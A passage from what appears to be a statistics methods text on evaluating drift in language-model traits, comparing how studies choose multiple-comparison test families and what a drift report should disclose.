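*Memory Canonicalization* (Vadnere and Lonarkar, 2026) reports a pilot study whose main result depends on the choice of test family. The study examined drift between different models, not between versions of one model. AI assistants can store notes about a user, and two models may interpret the same note differently. The researchers rewrote each of 176 invented notes in two ways. One version spelled out any ambiguous conditions and dates, and the other also stated the emotional content explicitly. They measured how well three models agreed about the facts (172 usable notes) and about the emotions (86 notes).

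Comparing the three versions in pairs gives three tests for each measure, or six in all. The lowest p-value was 0.010, for better agreement about emotions with the fully rewritten notes than with the originals. The other five were above 0.10.

| Family | Tests | First threshold | Does 0.010 pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both measures, all pairs of versions | 6 | 0.0083 | no |
| Agreement about emotions, all pairs of versions | 3 | 0.0167 | yes |
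| Original against fully rewritten notes, both measures | 2 | 0.025 | yes |

Vadnere and Lonarkar used the family of six and reported no significant results under Bonferroni, Holm or BH. That family suits the claim that rewriting notes makes models agree more, since an improvement on either measure would support it. The second family is enough for the narrower claim that rewriting makes models agree more about emotions. Vadnere and Lonarkar stated separate hypotheses for factual and emotional drift, so they could have defended either choice.

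The result also depends on the choice of test. The 0.010 comes from a t-test, but the researchers also ran a Wilcoxon signed-rank test on each comparison, which uses the ranks of the differences and doesn't assume they are normally distributed. For the same comparison it gave a p-value of 0.006, which passes even in the family of six. According to a note under the results table, none of the six tests reached the threshold, but this is true only of the t-tests. However, an evaluator who runs both tests on all six comparisons and reports the better result has run 12 tests, and 0.006 is above the threshold for 12, which is 0.05/12.

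The researchers acknowledge that they chose the correction after collecting the data. They had also looked at the running averages five times during collection. In the early looks, the clearest trend was in agreement about facts, but it disappeared in the full sample. If they had fixed the test family at that stage, it might have contained only the factual tests.

They probably didn't choose the family to suit the result, since their best result was not significant in it and they call the findings exploratory. But if they had used two families of three tests and reported one significant result, readers could not have known whether they chose the families before or after seeing the p-values.

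### Where recent studies draw the line

Other recent studies of language models group their tests into families in very different ways. *Do AI Personas Grow?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had 11 models each play 100 invented people. The models answered a personality questionnaire in character, learned of a life event such as a divorce or a promotion, and answered the questionnaire again. *Temporal Flattening in LLM-Generated Text* (Cao, Go and colleagues, 2026) compared how much the writing of 412 people changed over the years with how much model-written text on the same topics changed. *More Than Just Style* trained small models to prefer either logic or feelings, and tested whether the training affected their judgments.

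| Study | What it tested | Family |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Whether each of five traits moved after each of 11 events in each of 11 models | One BH family of 605 |
| Wang and colleagues | Differences between events | A BH family of 11 for each model |
| Cao and colleagues | Year-to-year variability of 20 features of writing | A BH family of 20 for each model |
| Cao and colleagues | Total drift in vocabulary, meaning and tone | 18 tests, reported without a correction |
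| *More Than Just Style* | Judgments, choices and abilities | A Holm family for each named group of tests |
| Abeliuk and colleagues | Word use in advice to users of different social status | FDR control within each comparison of word use |

Two studies from earlier sections applied stricter corrections. Chang and colleagues treated 48 tests as one family, and *evalci* did the same with 36. The *evalci* paper was right to count every pair of models, not just the eight pairs it highlighted that were adjacent in the ranking, because the data determined the ranking and any two models could have ended up adjacent.

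When all 11 models share one test family, each model's result depends on the other ten. In Wang and colleagues' study, MiMo-V2.5-Pro gave the least consistent ratings, and in each of its 55 combinations of event and trait, more than 60% of its personas moved. If all 55 tests are significant, the threshold for the next p-value in the family is at least 56 × 0.05/605, or 0.0046. A model tested by itself would start at a threshold of 0.05/55, or 0.0009. One erratic model can therefore make it easier to flag movement in the others, as Finner and Roters warned.

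Separate families for each model avoid this, but they don't control the error rate across the whole study. If there were no real differences and the models' results were independent, the chance of at least one false flag would be up to 43% across Wang and colleagues' 11 families of tests between events, and up to 14% across Cao and colleagues' three families. That is acceptable for a reader who uses one of the models, but not for a conclusion about language models in general that is based on whichever model produced a flag.

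A large family also makes it easier to report that nothing differs. Wang and colleagues tested whether male and female personas moved in the expected direction equally often in 297 combinations, and no difference survived BH. For one combination to pass alone in a family of 297, its p-value would have to be at most 0.00017. Even if all 100 personas moved, that would require a gap of about 38 percentage points between men and women. They also made ten comparisons between world regions for each combination, which adds 2,970 tests, but they don't make clear whether these belong to the same family. Their better evidence is a direct measurement showing that the median change typically varied between demographic groups by only about 0.04 points on a five-point scale.

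Sometimes the choice of test family makes no difference. All of Cao and colleagues' 18 p-values for total drift are either below 0.0001 or equal to 1.000, so any of the usual corrections would give the same result. The choice of a one-sided test had more effect. The six p-values of 1.000 come from tests of whether people's vocabulary changed more than the models'. The models' vocabulary changed more for at least two-thirds of the people, which a test in that direction can't detect.

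*More Than Just Style* contains the clearest example of a result that depends on the family. One of its checks uses Circa, a dataset of indirect answers to questions in ten kinds of everyday situation. The test swaps the two models' labels for a whole situation at a time. Ten situations allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 arrangements, so the lowest possible two-sided p-value is 2/1,024, or 0.00195.

The paper has one family of 12 tests on how often a model judged a reply unclear and another of 24 tests on how well it classified the replies. All 36 results are significant after Holm's correction. In a single family, Holm's first threshold would have been 0.05/36, or about 0.0014. The test can't produce a p-value that low, so Holm's method couldn't have flagged any result. BH would have flagged all 36, because the highest p-value, 0.0156, is below 0.05.

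A second example comes from a test of whether models change their choices between gambles when the expected payoffs are spelled out. The paper treats all 12 comparisons as one family and reports that five pass. With a separate family for each of the four models, seven would pass. Adding the 12 tests from a smaller first run to the single family would leave only four. Readers can work this out because the paper lists every raw p-value. It also states that the researchers planned the analysis after the models had produced their answers.

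Abeliuk and colleagues recommend choosing the measures in advance, as in a preregistered study, so researchers can't report only the ones that turn out significant. They also want audits to measure many aspects of a response at once, and every added measure makes the test family larger.

### Two claims and four views on correction

Statisticians and epidemiologists have argued for decades about whether to correct for multiple comparisons at all, partly because they have different claims in mind. An evaluator might use the battery to claim that "this model drifted somewhere" or, if all the shifts in the honesty domain were decreases, that "this model became less honest".

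In 1990, the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman argued against routine correction for multiple comparisons. He thought it assumes that chance is the first explanation for everything in the data, whereas scientists study a world full of real causes. Correction reduces false leads but also hides real ones, and he thought researchers should be willing to follow leads that may turn out to be wrong. He also objected that the evidence for one association shouldn't depend on how many others the researcher examined.

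Rothman's argument works well for the claim about honesty. H2's p-value is 0.0108 whether or not the evaluator also measured privacy, and it seems odd that 16 tests on other subjects would remove its flag. But the argument fails for the claim that the model drifted somewhere. Without a correction, an evaluator testing 20 independent traits would report drift in 64% of unchanged models. Rothman's assumption about real causes is also weaker here than in epidemiology, because some updates change nothing. When Kübler and colleagues ran one model in four equivalent ways, every difference was due to chance.

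The psychologist Mark Rubin argues that researchers need to correct for multiple comparisons if any one significant result would be enough to support a joint claim. They don't need to if the joint claim requires every result to be significant, or if each result supports only a claim about the hypothesis it tests.

Under this rule, "drifted somewhere" requires a correction over all 20 tests, because a flag on any trait would support it. The battery passes, since H1's p-value is below 0.0025. "Became less honest" has at least three possible meanings, and the same four p-values give different answers:

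| Meaning of "less honest" | Requirement | Supported? |
|---|---|---|
| H1 fell, where the evaluator named H1 in advance | H1's p-value is at most 0.05 | yes (0.00047) |
| At least one of the four honesty traits fell | The lowest p-value is at most 0.05/4 | yes (0.00047) |
| All four honesty traits fell | Every p-value is at most 0.05 | no (H4 is 0.3681) |

The third meaning needs no correction, for the same reason that an approval needs none when every trait must pass its equivalence test. But a single noisy trait can block a true claim.

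Rubin's rule is the most useful of the four because it derives the family from the claim. But an evaluator could abuse it by describing 20 uncorrected tests as 20 separate claims. Readers will tend to combine them, particularly if the summary mentions only the traits that moved. The exemption from correction is safe only for a trait the evaluator named in advance. If the evaluator picked H1 because it had the lowest p-value of the 20, the real claim is that at least one trait moved, and the family is all 20 tests.

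Sander Greenland, another epidemiologist, puts the emphasis on the costs of errors. He argued in 2021 that the right threshold is very sensitive to these costs, so people with different interests will inevitably disagree about corrections unless they state the costs openly. One way to express this is as a rule for a single trait. Let u be the probability that the trait did not change. Flagging it has the lower expected cost if

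cost of missed drift / cost of a false flag > u / (1 − u).

Under the shrinkage section's two priors for local false discovery rates, O2 has a 15% or 30% probability of being unchanged, which makes the right-hand side 0.18 or 0.43. An evaluator who considers missed drift in oversight at least half as bad as a false flag should therefore flag O2, although Holm's method doesn't. For F1, the right-hand side is 0.45 or 1.13, so the decision depends much more on the prior.

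The number of tests doesn't appear in this rule. Other traits matter only because they help the evaluator estimate u, which is why Greenland prefers multilevel models to conventional corrections. The harm from a false report depends on what happens next. A false report that a model "drifted somewhere" does little harm if it only leads to a retest, but a false report that it "became less honest" does serious harm if customers abandon the model. The weakness of this approach is that few evaluators can quantify either harm, and a developer and an outside auditor would probably choose different figures.

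Drug regulators can't leave the choice to the company running a trial, so they have fixed rules. Guidance that the US Food and Drug Administration finalized in 2022 sorts a trial's outcomes, or endpoints, into primary, secondary and exploratory ones before the trial begins. If success on any one of several primary endpoints would be enough to show that the drug works, the company must control the familywise error rate over them. If the drug has to succeed on all of them, no correction is needed. Exploratory endpoints need no correction either, but the company can't base a claim on them.

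A battery could follow the same scheme. The evaluator would name a few traits as confirmatory, correct over those, and report the rest as exploratory leads. The evaluator could then claim that a model "became less honest" only if they had named the honesty traits in advance. The claim that a model "drifted somewhere" would need a correction over all the confirmatory traits, and a change in an exploratory trait couldn't support it.

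However, these rules guard against companies that profit from a false claim of benefit. A developer testing its own model usually has the opposite incentive, because missed drift lets the release go ahead. European regulators recognized this difference in their 2002 guidance, calling correction counterproductive when many tests are used to flag a drug's possible harms. For AI models, the counterpart of the strict rule for benefits would be to require strong evidence for a developer's claim that its model's traits stayed the same, which means correcting the equivalence tests.

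### What a report has to state

Since evaluators can defend several families for the same data, readers need enough information to apply a different one. A drift report should include:

- **The claim.** "Drifted somewhere", "at least one honesty trait fell" and "H1 fell" need different families, so the report should use one of these exact forms instead of a general phrase such as "values changed".
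- **The family and its size.** Naming a method is not enough. Elcock and colleagues applied Holm's method "across metrics", which could mean 15 tests or 60.
- **Every test the evaluator ran.** This includes traits that didn't move, alternative tests of the same comparison, and any results that the evaluator looked at before the data were complete.
- **When the evaluator fixed the family.** A dated plan from before the run is the best evidence. If there is no plan, the report should say so, as Vadnere and Lonarkar's does.
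- **Raw and adjusted p-values for all traits.** Readers can recalculate any correction from the raw values, but not from a list of flags.
- **The results under a rival family.** The evaluator should choose the family that a critic would prefer. For a claim of drift, that is usually a larger family. For a claim that nothing drifted, it is a smaller one.

For the battery, suppose the evaluator had planned to use Holm's method within each domain. The rival family would be all 20 traits:

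| Trait | Raw p-value | Adjusted within its domain | Adjusted over all 20 traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | 0.00047 | 0.002 | 0.009 |
| A1 | 0.0019 | 0.008 | 0.036 |
| O1 | 0.0027 | 0.011 | 0.049 |
| H2 | 0.0108 | 0.032 | 0.18 |
| O2 | 0.0124 | 0.037 | 0.20 |
| H3 | 0.0278 | 0.056 | 0.42 |
| F1 | 0.0455 | 0.18 | 0.64 |

H1, A1 and O1 pass in both families, though O1 only just passes in the larger one. H3 and F1 fail in both. H2 and O2 pass only within their domains, so an evaluator who reports them as drift should explain why each domain counts as a separate question.
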